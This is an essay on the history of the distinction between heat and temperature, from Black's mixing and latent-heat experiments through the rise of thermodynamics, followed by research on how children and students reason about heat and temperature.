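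Black's third case is Fahrenheit's mixture of three measures of mercury and two of water. If one liquid starts at 100 degrees and the other at 150, the mixture settles at 125 whichever is hotter. Each liquid changes by 25 degrees, so the same amount of heat warms two measures of water as much as three of mercury.

Fenby says that from the seventeenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, people commonly assumed that heat is conserved, though they seldom said so. The assumption comes easily to anyone who thinks of heat as a fluid, since a fluid does not vanish when it moves from one vessel to another. Black leaned towards the fluid view and used the phrase "the matter of heat", but he insisted that one could measure heat without deciding what it is. Those who thought that heat was a motion of particles also assumed that it is conserved. In present physics, the assumption is very nearly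 true of water and mercury shaken together in a closed, insulated vessel, because the liquids do not react and the shaking adds little energy. It is false in general because work can also warm a body.

The same idea explained Martine's trials. Black supposed that the fire gave heat equally to the two glasses, which is plausible because they were alike and equally far from it. Mercury needs less heat per degree, so it warmed faster. In the cold air, he said, the two liquids "at first" lost heat equally fast, and the mercury dropped further for the same loss. The qualifier "at first" is correct because a body that has cooled further gives up its heat more slowly.

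Black called the agreement between the two experiments remarkable. Both showed that mercury warms faster than water, but their figures do not match very well. Fahrenheit's ratio implies that mercury should warm one and a half times as fast, while Martine found that it warmed almost twice as fast. Martine's figure was probably more accurate. Present values give 2.2 times for the liquids alone, and the glass vessels, which also had to warm up, would have lowered the figure somewhat.

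### Quantity and intensity

Black thought that the old rules rested on confusing two plainly different things, the quantity of heat in a body and its "general strength or intensity", by which he meant what a thermometer shows. Boerhaave and Musschenbroek had found that the intensity was equal in gold, air and feathers, and had taken this to mean that the quantity of heat was equal too.

Black explained the difference with an imaginary case. A thousand objects of the same size but different materials sit in a room until they all reach the same temperature. Then a great mass of red-hot iron is brought in, enough to warm every object by 20 degrees. Although each warms equally, the objects do not take equal amounts of heat from the iron. Each takes the amount its material requires, and perhaps no two take precisely the same. According to Black, no general principle could predict these amounts,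 so a substance's capacity had to be found by experiment.

*Black, Joseph* quotes student notes that contain a simpler version with one substance. Black told his class that two pounds of water must contain twice the heat of one pound at the same thermometer reading, because they take twice as long to heat. This gave him a second way to measure quantity of heat, using the time spent over a steady fire. The article traces the method to Isaac Newton, who in 1701 had used cooling times to estimate temperatures too high for his thermometer.

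So Black could measure quantity of heat by how long a body spends over a steady source, or by how many degrees it warms a known amount of water. Neither method measures the body's own temperature, whereas the Florentines had judged molten tin's degree of heat by how much it warmed water.

Black's conclusion that bodies of the same size and temperature may contain very different quantities of heat goes a little further than his evidence. Mixing experiments measure how much heat a body takes in or gives out as its temperature changes, not how much it holds in total. Finding the total would require knowing how the body behaves all the way down to the point at which it has no heat left, and nobody in the eighteenth century could test that.

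His diagnosis of Boerhaave is also open to question. By the rule of volume, a bath holds more heat than a cup at the same thermometer reading, because it has more room for fire. Boerhaave could therefore distinguish the total heat in a body from the reading, much as Oresme had distinguished the quantity of a quality from its intensity. He did not distinguish the reading from the amount of heat in each unit of volume. But he might have had separate concepts of these and wrongly believed that they always rise and fall together, which would be a factual mistake rather than evidence of a single concept.

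Fahrenheit's experiment corrected Boerhaave on the rule of weight, which is Carey's example of a factual mistake. Boerhaave then adopted a rule that the same experiment refuted. This looks more like confusion than a factual error, though he may have thought the small gap between 120 and 125 unimportant. His reason for the rule is better evidence for Black's diagnosis, because he and Musschenbroek inferred equal quantities of heat from equal thermometer readings, as though the reading itself measured quantity. But one textbook argument is too little evidence to conclude that Boerhaave could not have understood the distinction between heat and temperature if someone had put it to him.

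### Measuring the capacities

Black had reached his conclusion by thinking about other people's experiments, and he left the subject alone for about four years. James Watt, then a young instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, brought him back to it. Watt was trying to improve the Newcomen engine, an early steam engine whose cylinder took up heat from the steam and lost it to cold water at every stroke, so it mattered how much heat different materials absorb. Fenby credits Watt with the first measurements of heat capacity, but *Black, Joseph* treats the measurements that Watt, Black and Black's student William Irvine made from 1764 as together the earliest on record. It says Watt seems to have been the first to urge a systematic investigation.

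They used what people later called the method of mixtures. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ and specific heats c₁ and c₂ start at temperatures t₁ and t₂, and settle at t. If no heat is lost, then

m₁c₁(t₁ − t) = m₂c₂(t − t₂)

Irvine appears to have been the first to state this relation correctly. The masses can be weighed and the temperature changes read off a thermometer, so the experiment gives the ratio of the two specific heats. In Black's example, mercury is 13.6 times as heavy as the same volume of water, so the relation gives 13.6 × c × 30 = 1 × 1 × 20, where c is the specific heat of mercury relative to that of water. This makes c about one-twentieth. The present value is about one-thirtieth.

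The method fails if the two bodies react, as sulphuric acid and water do, because the reaction heats or cools the mixture. Irvine instead mixed each liquid separately with a third substance, such as pounded glass, that reacted with neither. When Black moved to Edinburgh in 1766, Irvine continued the measurements in Glasgow.

Henry Cavendish made a series of mixing experiments in London at about the same time, and his notes include the date February 1765. He found that cold mercury cooled hot water only about one thirty-first as much as an equal weight of cold water did, although he wrote that one would naturally expect the two to have the same effect. His figure was much closer to the present value than Fahrenheit's, and it barely changed when he used hot mercury and cold water instead. He also tried alcohol, sand, iron filings, marble, charcoal and several other materials. He wrote up the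 work but did not publish it.

Crawford, who had attended Irvine's lectures in the winter of 1776, used the method to measure the heat capacities of gases, which he needed for his theory of how animals keep warm. He heated two gases in identical thin brass cylinders, plunged the cylinders into equal amounts of water, and compared how much the water warmed. As Fenby points out, a small volume of gas carries so little heat that the temperature differences were tiny, the corrections were large, and the results were worthless. Crawford's theory depended on these results, and better measurements in 1812 showed it to be untenable. The method worked much better for solids and liquids, though Lavoisier and Laplace distrusted it enough to build a calorimeter that measured heat by the ice it melted.

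### Who was first

Black published nothing on heat, so priority is hard to establish. The date of 1760 comes from the *Lectures*, which John Robison, his former student and later colleague, edited from Black's manuscript notes and published in 1803. An anonymous version of the lectures had appeared in 1770, presumably without Black's permission. Crawford's book on animal heat came out in 1779. João Jacinto de Magellan, a Portuguese natural philosopher living in London, published the first table of specific heats in 1780, using values from Crawford and the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan. The Swedish physicist Johan Carl Wilcke published his own measurements soon afterwards, and the *Lectures* recommend them as valuable.

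Historians have therefore dated the discovery differently. Kopp, in *Investigations of the Specific Heat of Solid Bodies* (1865), says it was distinctly proved in about 1780 that equal weights of different substances need different amounts of heat to warm by the same amount. That date fits the publications of Crawford, Magellan and Wilcke. The date would be 1764 if based on the first known measurements, or 1760 if based on Black's own account of when he had the idea.

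Historians also disagree about who introduced the terms. The nineteenth-century historian Whewell says that Irvine introduced "capacity for heat" and that Wilcke replaced it with "specific heat". Fenby credits "specific heat" to Magellan, who used it in French in 1780. In the *Lectures*, Black asks permission to use the word "capacity" as if he had coined it, but this doesn't settle who did, because some of the wording may be Robison's.

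Robison was not a neutral editor. In his preface to Black's *Lectures*, he explains that Black's executors wanted to forestall an edition based on students' notes, which he describes as full of mistakes. They chose him partly because he would probably be anxious to support Black's "claims to eminence". He pieced the text together from sparse notes and admitted in a letter to Black's brother that he had "manufactured" one of the lectures. Fenby advises historians to prefer the surviving student notes. On the most important point, though, those notes support the *Lectures*, since the passage about the two pounds of water explicitly distinguishes quantity of heat from intensity.

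McKie and Heathcote's larger claim was that nobody before Black had distinguished quantity of heat from temperature. *Black, Joseph* rejects this, saying that others had noticed the distinction but Black was the first to see its importance and use it systematically. That seems the better description. Richmann's rule needs a quantity that grows with mass, and Boerhaave's fire was also a quantity. But neither man had a way to find out that equal thermometer readings in different substances can correspond to unequal quantities of heat. Black got that result from an experiment Boerhaave had already published.

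## Latent heat and the later history of both concepts

Even if they accepted Black's reading of Fahrenheit's mercury experiment, people could still measure quantity of heat with a thermometer alone by counting a degree of mercury as two-thirds of a degree of water. This kind of correction fails for melting. Heat flows into a lump of ice for hours while a thermometer in the meltwater stays at 32 °F, and a rise of zero degrees multiplied by any factor is still zero. De Oliveira says that melting and boiling showed the distinction between heat and temperature unambiguously.

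### Slow thaws and sudden freezing

Black studied melting before he studied mercury. He says that when he began lecturing in Glasgow in 1757, everyone believed that a solid at its melting point needs very little more heat to become liquid.

He objected that a whole snowdrift should then turn to water within minutes, because in a thaw the air soon warms the snow to its melting point and keeps supplying heat. The floods would be far worse than any that people see. But large drifts survive many weeks of warm weather, and some of the ice in a thatched ice-house lasts until the end of summer.

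Black argued that ice melts slowly even though it takes in heat quickly. It rapidly draws heat from a warm hand, and a lump hung by a thread in a warm room constantly cools the air touching it, which sinks in a cold stream. Yet the water dripping from the lump is no warmer than the ice. The ice has absorbed a great deal of heat, and the only effect has been to melt it.

Black also found evidence that water releases heat when it freezes. Fahrenheit had removed the air from some water, sealed it in small glass globes, and left them in frosty weather until they were six or seven degrees below freezing. The water stayed liquid until he picked the globes up and shook them, when ice suddenly formed. A thermometer in such water jumps to the freezing point, although nothing nearby is warm enough to heat it. Fenby quotes Black's explanation of where the heat came from, which Black put as a question: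 "Is not this the heat that is unnecessary to ice?" Liquid water at the freezing point holds more heat than ice at the same temperature, and gives out the difference when it freezes.

Black noticed that only a small part of the water freezes at first, in feathers of ice with liquid between them. He later found that freezing a pound of water gives out enough heat to warm a pound of water by about 142 degrees. Freezing one-twentieth of the water is therefore enough to warm the whole by about 7 degrees, after which the rest can freeze only as fast as heat escapes.

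The Florentine academicians had probably seen the same kind of sudden freezing a century earlier, but their thermometer was in the ice outside the ball, so it could not show the water getting warmer.

### Two measurements

Black taught the idea for about five years before he and his students measured the effect. In one method they hung equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. In Fenby's figures the water warmed by 14 °F an hour, and the ice took 10 hours to melt. If the room gave heat to both at the same rate, the ice had taken in

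14 × 10 = 140 °F

A latent heat of "140 °F" means the heat that would warm the same mass of liquid water by 140 °F, although nothing has warmed by that much. The water's rate of warming has to come from early in the trial, because heat enters the water more slowly as its temperature approaches the room's, while the ice stays at 32 °F throughout. An average over a longer period would make the latent heat look too small.

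The other method was a mixing experiment. Equal masses of boiling water and ice at its melting point settled at 50 °F. The hot water had cooled by 212 − 50 = 162 degrees. Of the heat it lost, 50 − 32 = 18 degrees' worth had warmed the melted ice, which left

162 − 18 = 144 °F

for the melting itself. Black's *Lectures* give a simpler case, in which he put ice into an equal quantity of water at 176 °F and ended with water just ready to freeze. All 144 degrees had gone into melting. If melting needed almost no heat, the mixture should have settled near 104 °F, the midpoint.

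The two methods are open to different errors. The room might not heat the ice and the water equally, and a mixture can lose heat to its vessel and the air. Their agreement to within 3 per cent is therefore stronger evidence than either result alone. The modern value is about 143.5 °F.

Black also reported that if he added a little sea salt and heated the water only to 166 or 170 °F, the mixture ended up colder than the ice had been at the start. Salt lowers the freezing point, so the ice keeps melting below 32 °F and absorbs heat from the liquid as it melts.

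Black treated boiling in the same way. If water at 212 °F needed only a little more heat to become steam, he said, a whole kettle would explode like gunpowder. *Revisiting Black's Experiments on the Latent Heats of Water* (2002) quotes his description of the boiling trial, in which he set flat-bottomed tin vessels over a fire with a small quantity of water at 50 °F. According to Whewell, a kettle took four minutes to reach boiling and twenty more to boil dry. The water gained 162 degrees in the first four minutes, so twenty more at the same rate would supply heat equivalent to 810 degrees. Whewell says that Black calculated 940, but with those times the water would have had to start at 24 °F, which is below freezing. The present value is about 970. Watt got closer than Black by condensing a known mass of steam in a known mass of cold water and measuring how much the water warmed.

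### Irvine's alternative

Black thought of latent heat as an ingredient. Water was ice combined with a quantity of heat, and steam was water combined with more. His student Irvine thought that melting hid nothing. Liquid water has a greater heat capacity than ice, so it needs more heat to stand at the same temperature, as a wide jar needs more water than a narrow one to fill to the same level. If capacities do not vary with temperature, the latent heat is

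L = (c_water − c_ice) × θ

where θ is the number of degrees between the melting point and the point at which a body has no heat at all.

Anyone who knew L and the two capacities could therefore calculate absolute zero. The chemist Johan Gadolin got about −1,400 °F, and Crawford got −1,500 °F from measurements on hydrogen and oxygen. Crawford took the agreement as strong support for Irvine, but Fenby shows that it was luck, because the calculation magnifies small errors. If ice had nine-tenths of water's capacity, absolute zero would lie 1,440 degrees below freezing, and if it had eight-tenths, only 720. The modern ratio is about one-half, which gives 288, and the true figure is 492. Lavoisier and Laplace found that five estimates of absolute zero disagreed badly, but they did not reject the theory, because an error of one-fortieth in their specific heats would account for the disagreement.

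Irvine was wrong, but he and Black were arguing about a matter of fact, and both used the same two quantities to state it.

### The ice calorimeter

Black's measurements of quantity of heat all relied on a thermometer at some point. In the winter of 1782–3, Lavoisier and Laplace measured heat without one, by the weight of ice it melted. Laplace presented the results to the French Academy of Sciences in June 1783.

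They put a warm body in a chamber surrounded by melting ice, with a separate outer jacket of ice to keep out the heat of the room. The body cooled to the temperature of the ice, and because melting ice does not get warmer, all the heat the body gave up went into melting. They drained off the water and weighed it. In modern units, melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules, so a kilogram of iron that cools from 100 °C to 0 °C, and gives up about 45,000 joules, melts about 135 grams.

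The experimenter can find how much heat the iron gave up by weighing the melted ice, but he also needs the iron's starting temperature to calculate its specific heat. Lavoisier and Laplace also measured the heat given off by burning, by mixing liquids and by a live guinea pig. The guinea pig stays at about the same temperature while it gives off heat, so a formula that multiplies its mass by its change in temperature would give about zero.

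Heat now had its own measuring instrument, the calorimeter, and De Oliveira accordingly interprets heat in this period as the quantity a calorimeter measures. Lavoisier and Laplace, like Black, left open what heat is. They assumed only that the amount of "free" heat stays the same when bodies simply mix. They claimed to be accurate to 1 part in 40, or even 1 in 60, though they quoted some heat capacities to six figures. Their calorimeter was awkward to use. The potter Josiah Wedgwood tried one and gave it up, and by the 1820s most experimenters preferred calorimeters filled with water.

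### From conserved heat to conserved energy

The idea of latent heat made the conservation of heat hard to refute, because heat that seemed to come from nowhere could always have been latent in the body before. For example, air warms when someone compresses it suddenly, although no heat enters it. In 1802 the French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot explained this by proposing that compression turns some of the air's latent heat into "sensible" heat, the kind a thermometer shows.

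Count Rumford made this explanation harder to accept in 1798, when he showed that friction seemed able to produce heat without limit. The rubbed metal also kept its usual thermal properties, which should have changed if rubbing had squeezed out hidden heat. In the 1840s the English physicist James Joule measured how much mechanical work produces a given amount of heat. A 772-pound weight falling one foot does enough work to warm a pound of water by 1 °F when used to stir it. Joule's experiments persuaded physicists that energy is conserved but heat alone is not.

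In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot assumed that all the heat a steam engine takes from its boiler reaches the condenser, and that heat does work by dropping from a high temperature to a low one, as a falling weight does. In fact some of the heat becomes work. If an engine takes 100 joules of heat from its boiler and does 20 joules of work, only 80 joules reach the condenser.

Thermodynamics, the theory that followed, no longer treats heat as something a body stores. De Oliveira says that it replaces heat as an elementary concept with the adiabatic wall, a wall that lets no heat through. Behind such a wall, only work can change a body's state, so the work done on the body measures the change in its internal energy. If the wall is not there, whatever part of the change the work does not account for is heat:

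Q = ΔU − W

where ΔU is the change in internal energy and W is the work done on the body.

Black's "quantity of heat" therefore has no exact counterpart in present physics. It is like internal energy in that a body contains it, and like heat in the modern sense in that it passes from hot bodies to cold ones. Fenby remarks that much eighteenth-century writing on heat becomes decidedly modern if one reads "energy" for "heat". The substitution works well for melting, because ice barely changes volume as it melts and almost all the heat it takes in becomes internal energy. It works less well for boiling, because some of the heat does not stay in the steam. A kilogram of water boiling away in the open takes in about 2.26 million joules, of which about 170,000 go into pushing back the air.

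Black separated heat from temperature, but he used one concept where physicists now use two, heat and internal energy. This caused him no trouble because his experiments involved very little work. His concept would be adequate in a world without engines or friction, much as Aristotle's concept of speed would be adequate in a world where all speeds were constant.

### Did "temperature" keep its meaning?

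In 1962 Feyerabend used temperature to illustrate his view that meanings change with theories. In mid-nineteenth-century thermodynamics, heat always flows from a hotter body to a colder one, whereas in the later statistical theory it almost always does, but can occasionally flow the other way. Feyerabend thought each theory's laws were built into its concept of temperature, so the two concepts were incommensurable. Kuhn, too, described scientific revolutions as episodes in which an incompatible theory replaces all or part of an older one, rather than simply adding to it.

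The physicist Travis Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that "temperature" kept its identity through two such changes. He begins with a thermometric stage, in which temperature is the property that thermometers measure and that is mainly responsible for how hot things feel. By the 1860s physicists could also define it by the motion of molecules. For a gas at absolute temperature T, the average energy of a molecule's movement from place to place is

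½mv² = (3/2)kT

where k is a constant. Ludwig Boltzmann's work then led to a statistical definition, in which temperature is the energy a body needs, at constant volume, to increase its entropy by one unit:

T = dE/dS

Entropy here is S = k log g, where g is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the body's overall condition.

Norsen's main point is that each definition explains the one before it. In a simple gas of N molecules with energy E, the number of arrangements is proportional to E raised to the power 3N/2. Entropy is then (3/2)Nk log E plus a constant, so dS/dE is 3Nk/2E. The reciprocal is T = 2E/3Nk, or E/N = (3/2)kT, which is the molecular formula. The statistical definition also explains why bodies in contact reach the same temperature. Energy passes between them until their total entropy reaches its maximum, where dS/dE is equal in both.

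Norsen argues, against Feyerabend, that the two theories contradict each other about a law and not about temperature. A physicist who says that heat sometimes flows from a colder body to a hotter one must mean by "colder" what the older theory meant. Supporters and opponents of the fluid theory of heat also agreed on the temperature of any particular object, and without that agreement they would have had nothing to dispute. Norsen thinks Feyerabend went wrong by equating a concept's meaning with its definition. Drawing partly on the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand's theory of concepts, he holds that a concept means the things it refers to, including their undiscovered features, and that a definition only summarizes what people know at the time.

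The philosopher Hilary Putnam had also defended stable meanings. He held that "water" refers to whatever has the same inner nature as the samples people first pointed to. Norsen thinks this does not help with temperature, because nobody can point to a temperature, and both the molecular and the statistical definitions could be said to describe its inner nature. He thinks people identified temperature by what they already knew about hot and cold things.

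His argument is convincing for the century and a half after Black, but one of his examples is awkward for it. An 1892 encyclopaedia called the phrase "temperature of space" meaningless, on the grounds that only matter can have a temperature. Within about a decade, Max Planck was assigning temperatures to radiation. Norsen says physicists had discovered that radiation has the same property as matter. A follower of Kuhn could reply that the encyclopaedia's author was stating what "temperature" meant to him, and that the meaning then changed.

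Norsen's standard is that the earlier definition must still hold in the later theory, and "heat" meets it less well. He quotes a dictionary definition of temperature that refers to "the amount of heat contained in the body", but there is no such amount in present physics. The break in meaning therefore seems to lie mostly in "heat", which fits Kuhn's later, local version of incommensurability better than Feyerabend's general one. The wider argument over the fluid theory continues. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, notes that philosophers have used the theory's history to support conflicting claims, and argues that ordinary standards of historical accuracy can help judge between them.

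### When temperature became a number

Norsen also claims that twentieth-century physicists mean by "temperature" exactly what people meant in the seventeenth century. This is hard to reconcile with his own account, in which forming the concept probably required distinguishing temperature from heat, and Black finished drawing that distinction in the mid-eighteenth century.

In *History of 'temperature'*, McCaskey (2020) traces the word and finds that the invention of the thermometer had little effect on the concept. "Temperature" meant a combination of qualities, especially contrary ones such as hot and cold or moist and dry. De Oliveira quotes a 1725 publication of Boyle's work that describes the temperature of the air as "neither considerably moist, nor considerably dry".

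Norsen believes people formed the modern concept of temperature when thermometer readings conflicted with touch. In 1615, Galileo's friend Sagredo used an early thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels the other way round. McCaskey replies that nobody needed a thermometer to learn that things can be hotter or colder than they feel. Potters had long judged how hot their kilns were by test pieces and the colour of the clay, and metalworkers had used the melting points of known materials.

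Norsen dates the first relevant use of the word "temperature" to 1626, but for more than a century afterwards people gave numbers to the "degree of heat" instead. One of the earliest numbered temperatures, and possibly the first, is the "temperature of 12 degrees" in a paper by the French physicist Jean-Antoine Nollet in the Paris Academy's volume for 1756, more than 140 years after Santorio's thermometer. The new usage spread over the next few decades. In 1753 the *Pennsylvania Gazette* reported that the liquor in a thermometer had risen thirty degrees, and in 1785 it gave sixty or seventy degrees as the proper temperature for adding rennet when making cheese.

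A thermoscope shows only which of two bodies is hotter, while a thermometer also shows by how much. Numbering the tube is not enough to turn one into the other, because the step from 40 to 50 might not match the step from 140 to 150. McCaskey gives much of the credit for the move from thermoscope to thermometer to Fahrenheit, whose thermometers were reliable, and to William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who tried to make the degree a true unit of measure. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) instead credits Black, at around 1760. Black's experiments with hot and cold water gave a reason to think that the steps were equal, at least in the heat water takes in.

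Equal steps on a temperature scale do not make it meaningful to say that one body is twice as hot as another. In 1848 Thomson complained that the scale in use was only "an arbitrary series of numbered points", because it depended on the substance in the thermometer. Norsen thinks Thomson's own scale was still arbitrary, and that ratios of temperature first made sense when physicists could compare the energies of molecules. By that comparison, a gas at 20 °C is about 3.5 per cent hotter than a gas at 10 °C.

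## What children and students say about heat and temperature

Children now see temperatures given as numbers, on ovens and in weather forecasts, years before anyone teaches them about heat. After learning to add numbers in school, some mistakenly add temperatures. Since the late 1970s, researchers have used this mistake, along with interviews, to find out whether children distinguish temperature from quantity of heat.

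### Two cups of water

The Israeli researchers Sidney Strauss, Ruth Stavy and Baruch Berkovitz asked children about mixing cups of water. For example, a child might have to say how hot the water will be after someone pours two cups, each holding 200 grams at 10 °C, into one jug.

The correct answer is 10 °C. The quantity of heat does double, since each cup would give up 200 × 10 = 2,000 calories in cooling to 0 °C and the jug would give up 4,000. But the jug holds 400 grams of water, and 4,000 ÷ 400 = 10. A child who answers 20 °C has treated temperature as an extensive quantity, doubling it as would be correct for heat.

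| Cups poured together | Correct temperature | Answer from adding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C and 10 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C |
| 60 °C and 20 °C | 40 °C | 80 °C |
| 2 °C and 2 °C | 2 °C | 4 °C |

Adding the temperatures of cups at 60 °C and 20 °C gives 80 °C for the mixture, which is hotter than the hot cup. People who have cooled a bath with cold water would not expect this. Mixing two cups at 2 °C helps to separate two mistakes. A child who thinks that cold adds up should say that the mixture is colder than either cup, whereas a child who adds the numbers gets 4 °C, which is warmer.

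In 1980 Stavy and Berkovitz described a conflict between two ways a child represents temperature, one in words and one in numbers. When the question is in words, a child may say that mixing two equally cold cups of water gives water that is just as cold. When thermometers show that both cups are at 10 degrees, the same child may add the readings and answer 20.

*Children's Ideas about Hot and Cold* (1984), a working paper from New Zealand's Learning in Science Project, also reports that children had fairly sound ideas about familiar events but a weaker grasp of temperature in numbers. The interviewers showed 25 children aged 8 to 11 cards picturing everyday situations, and asked them about mixing water, melting ice and using a thermometer.

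The 25 children generally believed that heat and temperature are the same and that a greater volume has more heat, or more cold, so many of them must have held both beliefs. Together, these beliefs imply that a full bath is hotter than a cup of water drawn from it, which a child with sound ideas about familiar events would presumably reject. We would expect this kind of conflict if children used one concept for both heat and temperature.

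On the mixing tasks, children can get worse with age before they improve. Strauss and Stavy found that when the question was in words, the youngest children tended to say, correctly, that the temperature stayed the same. Somewhat older children often thought that more water made it hotter or colder, and older children again answered correctly. Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped, and the National Research Council's *Taking Science to School* (2007) notes that children's knowledge of science sometimes grows this way. Correct answers to the numerical version came later still.

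The youngest children's correct answers probably do not show that they distinguish heat from temperature. A child who thinks only about whether the water is cold, and not about how much there is, will say that it stays the same. A wrong answer may be a sign of progress, because the child has noticed that the amount of water affects something but has not yet worked out what.

Wrong answers with numbers are also ambiguous. Most school problems about pouring two things together call for addition. Children have trouble with other intensive quantities too, such as sweetness and density, and some psychologists attribute this to difficulty with ratios. So a child could answer 20 °C out of arithmetic habit, whatever her concept of heat. Wrong answers in words are better evidence of a confused concept, because the child has no numbers to add.

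### What children say in interviews

Interviewers have also asked children open-ended questions about what heat is and how things become hot. Luce and Callanan (2020), in *Family Conversations About Heat and Temperature*, summarize the early work, including a 1978 study by Albert. Children under 6 seemed to think of heat and cold as distinct substances that belong to objects and can build up inside them. Preschoolers tended to answer as though being hot or cold were part of an object's nature. The oldest children, aged 9 or 10, mentioned heat passing by contact or across a distance.

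*The Developmental Progression of Children's Knowledge Construction* (1990), a cross-cultural study of 270 children aged 4 to 13, found a similar order. Researchers showed each child demonstrations of heating and cooling and then asked for explanations. The youngest children talked about the source of the heat but could not explain how it heated anything.

Erickson (1975), in *An analysis of children's ideas of heat phenomena*, looked at how such beliefs fit together. He identified typical beliefs and then studied them in twelve classes from grades 5, 7 and 9, roughly ages 10 to 15. He found three patterns, which he called the kinetic, caloric and children's viewpoints in a 1980 article. In the kinetic viewpoint heat is a motion of particles, and in the caloric viewpoint it is a fluid. The children's viewpoint covers ideas that match neither theory, such as heat as an active agent that works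 on objects from outside.

*Children's conceptions of heat and temperature* (Erickson, 1979) describes some more specific beliefs from interviews. Some children said there are two types of heat, hot heat and cold heat. Some said heat is a material like air or steam, and some said it is a form of energy. Others connected an object's temperature with its size, so they thought a large block of ice would be colder than a small one.

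Tiberghien (1985), in *The Development of Ideas with Teaching*, found that pupils in grades 6 to 8 thought heat and temperature were the same but used the words differently. They said that heat is hot, whereas temperature can be hot or cold. Many Europeans around 1700 would have agreed that heat refers only to what is hot, since they spoke of "the degree of heat" or "of cold".

Taber's *Temperature is measuring the heat of something* describes a pupil of 11 or 12, called Bill, who could not say what heat is but knew that people measure it in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit. He thought that heat and temperature were related but not exactly the same, and that "temperature is measuring the heat of something." Taber suspects that Bill was putting a vague idea into everyday language and did not firmly believe that a thermometer measures an amount of heat.

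Bill's answer shows why asking directly about the two words tells us little about whether someone has one concept or two. A person with a single concept could accept his sentence, because telling a thing from its measurement doesn't require telling two quantities apart. A person with two concepts could also accept it, if she took "heat" to mean hotness.

### Adolescents and adults

The same ideas appear among older students. Clough and Driver (1985) studied 84 students from three age groups in *Secondary students' conceptions of the conduction of heat* and found that ideas common among the younger students persisted among the older ones. Brook, Briggs and colleagues (1984) reported in *Secondary students' ideas about heat* that secondary students also said heat and temperature are the same. Some thought heat and cold are opposite fluids, and some thought certain substances are naturally colder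 than others.

Lewis and Linn (1994), in *Heat, Energy and Temperature Concepts of Adolescents, Adults and Experts*, compared 37 middle-school students with 9 adults and 8 scientists. They recorded beliefs such as that metals attract, hold or absorb cold, that wool warms things, and that insulators trap heat. One explanation of why insulators do not feel hot was that heat passes through them quickly and leaves. Heat actually passes through insulators slowly, but the guess is reasonable for someone who thinks that touch measures how much heat an object holds. A hot metal pan feels hotter than a wooden spoon at the same temperature because metal delivers heat to the hand faster. With so few adults and scientists, the comparison can show that a belief persists into adulthood but not how common it is among adults.

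Luce and Callanan describe a 2006 study in which Clark found that eighth graders, aged about 13 or 14, often contradicted themselves. A student might say at one point that metal and glass objects in an oven reach the same temperature, and at another that the metal gets hotter because it conducts well. One student thought that wood and metal would be equally hot in the trunk of a hot car but not in a hot oven. Others said that metal must be a good insulator because people wrap soda cans in foil to keep them cold.

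These contradictions are not the kind that point to a single concept for heat and temperature. The student with the car and the oven changed his mind about when objects reach the same temperature, a question about temperature alone.

University courses do not remove the difficulty entirely. Researchers have repeatedly found that engineering students confuse the factors that affect the rate of energy transfer with those that affect the total amount. George Martine made a similar mistake around 1740 in his experiment with mercury and water.

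Recent work suggests that such tests may underestimate students. In *Students know more than they can tell*, Priyadarshini, Dasgupta and Murthy (2023) studied novices who revised their own models of heat transfer. They argue that students have both unconscious and explicit models, and that teachers who attend only to the explicit ones may be misled. If this is right, an interview can miss knowledge that a student uses but cannot explain. It seems equally possible to overestimate a student who can recite the difference between heat and temperature but does not use it.

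### What children hear at home

Several researchers have suspected that everyday language misleads children, because people say things like "shut the door, you're letting the heat out," as if heat were a substance. To test this, Luce and Callanan studied recordings of American parents talking with children aged about 2 to 6. They searched five existing collections of family conversations and added a study in which 51 parents and children looked through a wordless picture book about a snowman who visits a house.

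One study classified 2,138 remarks that used words such as "hot," "cold," "warm" and "heat." Only 49 contained the word "heat," and parents made 42 of these. In 29 of the 42, or 69 per cent, the parent spoke of heat as a substance, as in "we don't have that kind of heat." The other 13 loosely described heating as a process. No parent described heat as energy passing between particles.

"Cold," with 931 uses, and "hot," with 818, were far more common. Parents mostly used them to describe an object, as in "my peas are cold." Such descriptions made up 66 to 83 per cent of the remarks in each collection. In most collections they were usually about things whose temperature soon changes, such as food, so a child could learn from them that being hot is temporary.

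Mealtime remarks were also more often about heating or cooling during cooking (67 per cent) than during eating (10 per cent), counting only remarks that the researchers could assign to one of the two. This fits what a parent needs to say, since the cook has to wait for the food to heat and the child who eats it needs to know whether it will burn her.

The recordings are several decades old, and because Luce and Callanan did not search them for "temperature," the study does not show how often children hear that word. It does make it less likely that children learn to think of heat as a substance mainly from the word "heat," since they rarely hear it. They hear much more about hot and cold things, which may help explain why preschoolers treat hotness as belonging to the object.

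The study also bears on an objection Carey considered in 1988, that it is hard to see how children who learn words from adults could attach different concepts to them. She answered that children match a new word to a concept they already have, so what they mean by it depends on their own view of the world as well as on what adults say. The objection is even weaker for heat, because adults at home rarely say anything that depends on the difference between heat and temperature.

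Ordinary conversation may also hide a difference in meaning. Carey describes a colleague who asked her 4-year-old son whether various animals have babies. He agreed that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and said that worms have short worms. To him, a baby was a helpless creature that a bigger one had to look after. Mother and son had used "baby" for years without noticing the difference until she asked an unusual question. The mixing task is similarly unusual, because parents and children rarely discuss the temperature of two equally cold cups of water.

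### Telling one concept from two

Most of the interviews were not designed to test whether children have one concept or two. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) explain in *On differentiation* why this is hard to test, using beliefs about weight that Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder reported. Some children thought that popcorn gets heavier when it pops, because it gets bigger. They might have had one concept covering size and weight, no concept of weight, or a false belief that size and weight always go together.

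Besides confused answers, Smith and colleagues looked for two other signs that a child's concept is undifferentiated. There is no kind of situation in which the child consistently uses only one part of the concept, and she has no beliefs about how its two parts are related, because she doesn't see them as two things. Black clearly had two concepts, since he had laws connecting quantity of heat with temperature.

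These tests require giving the same children many tasks. Smith and colleagues gave 78 children aged 3 to 9 a set of tasks on size, weight and density. The 3- and 4-year-olds distinguished size from weight but had no concept of density. Children of about 5 to 7 used "heavy" to mean both heavy and heavy for its size, which the researchers took as evidence that they had a single concept for weight and density. The 8- and 9-year-olds had separate concepts of weight and density.

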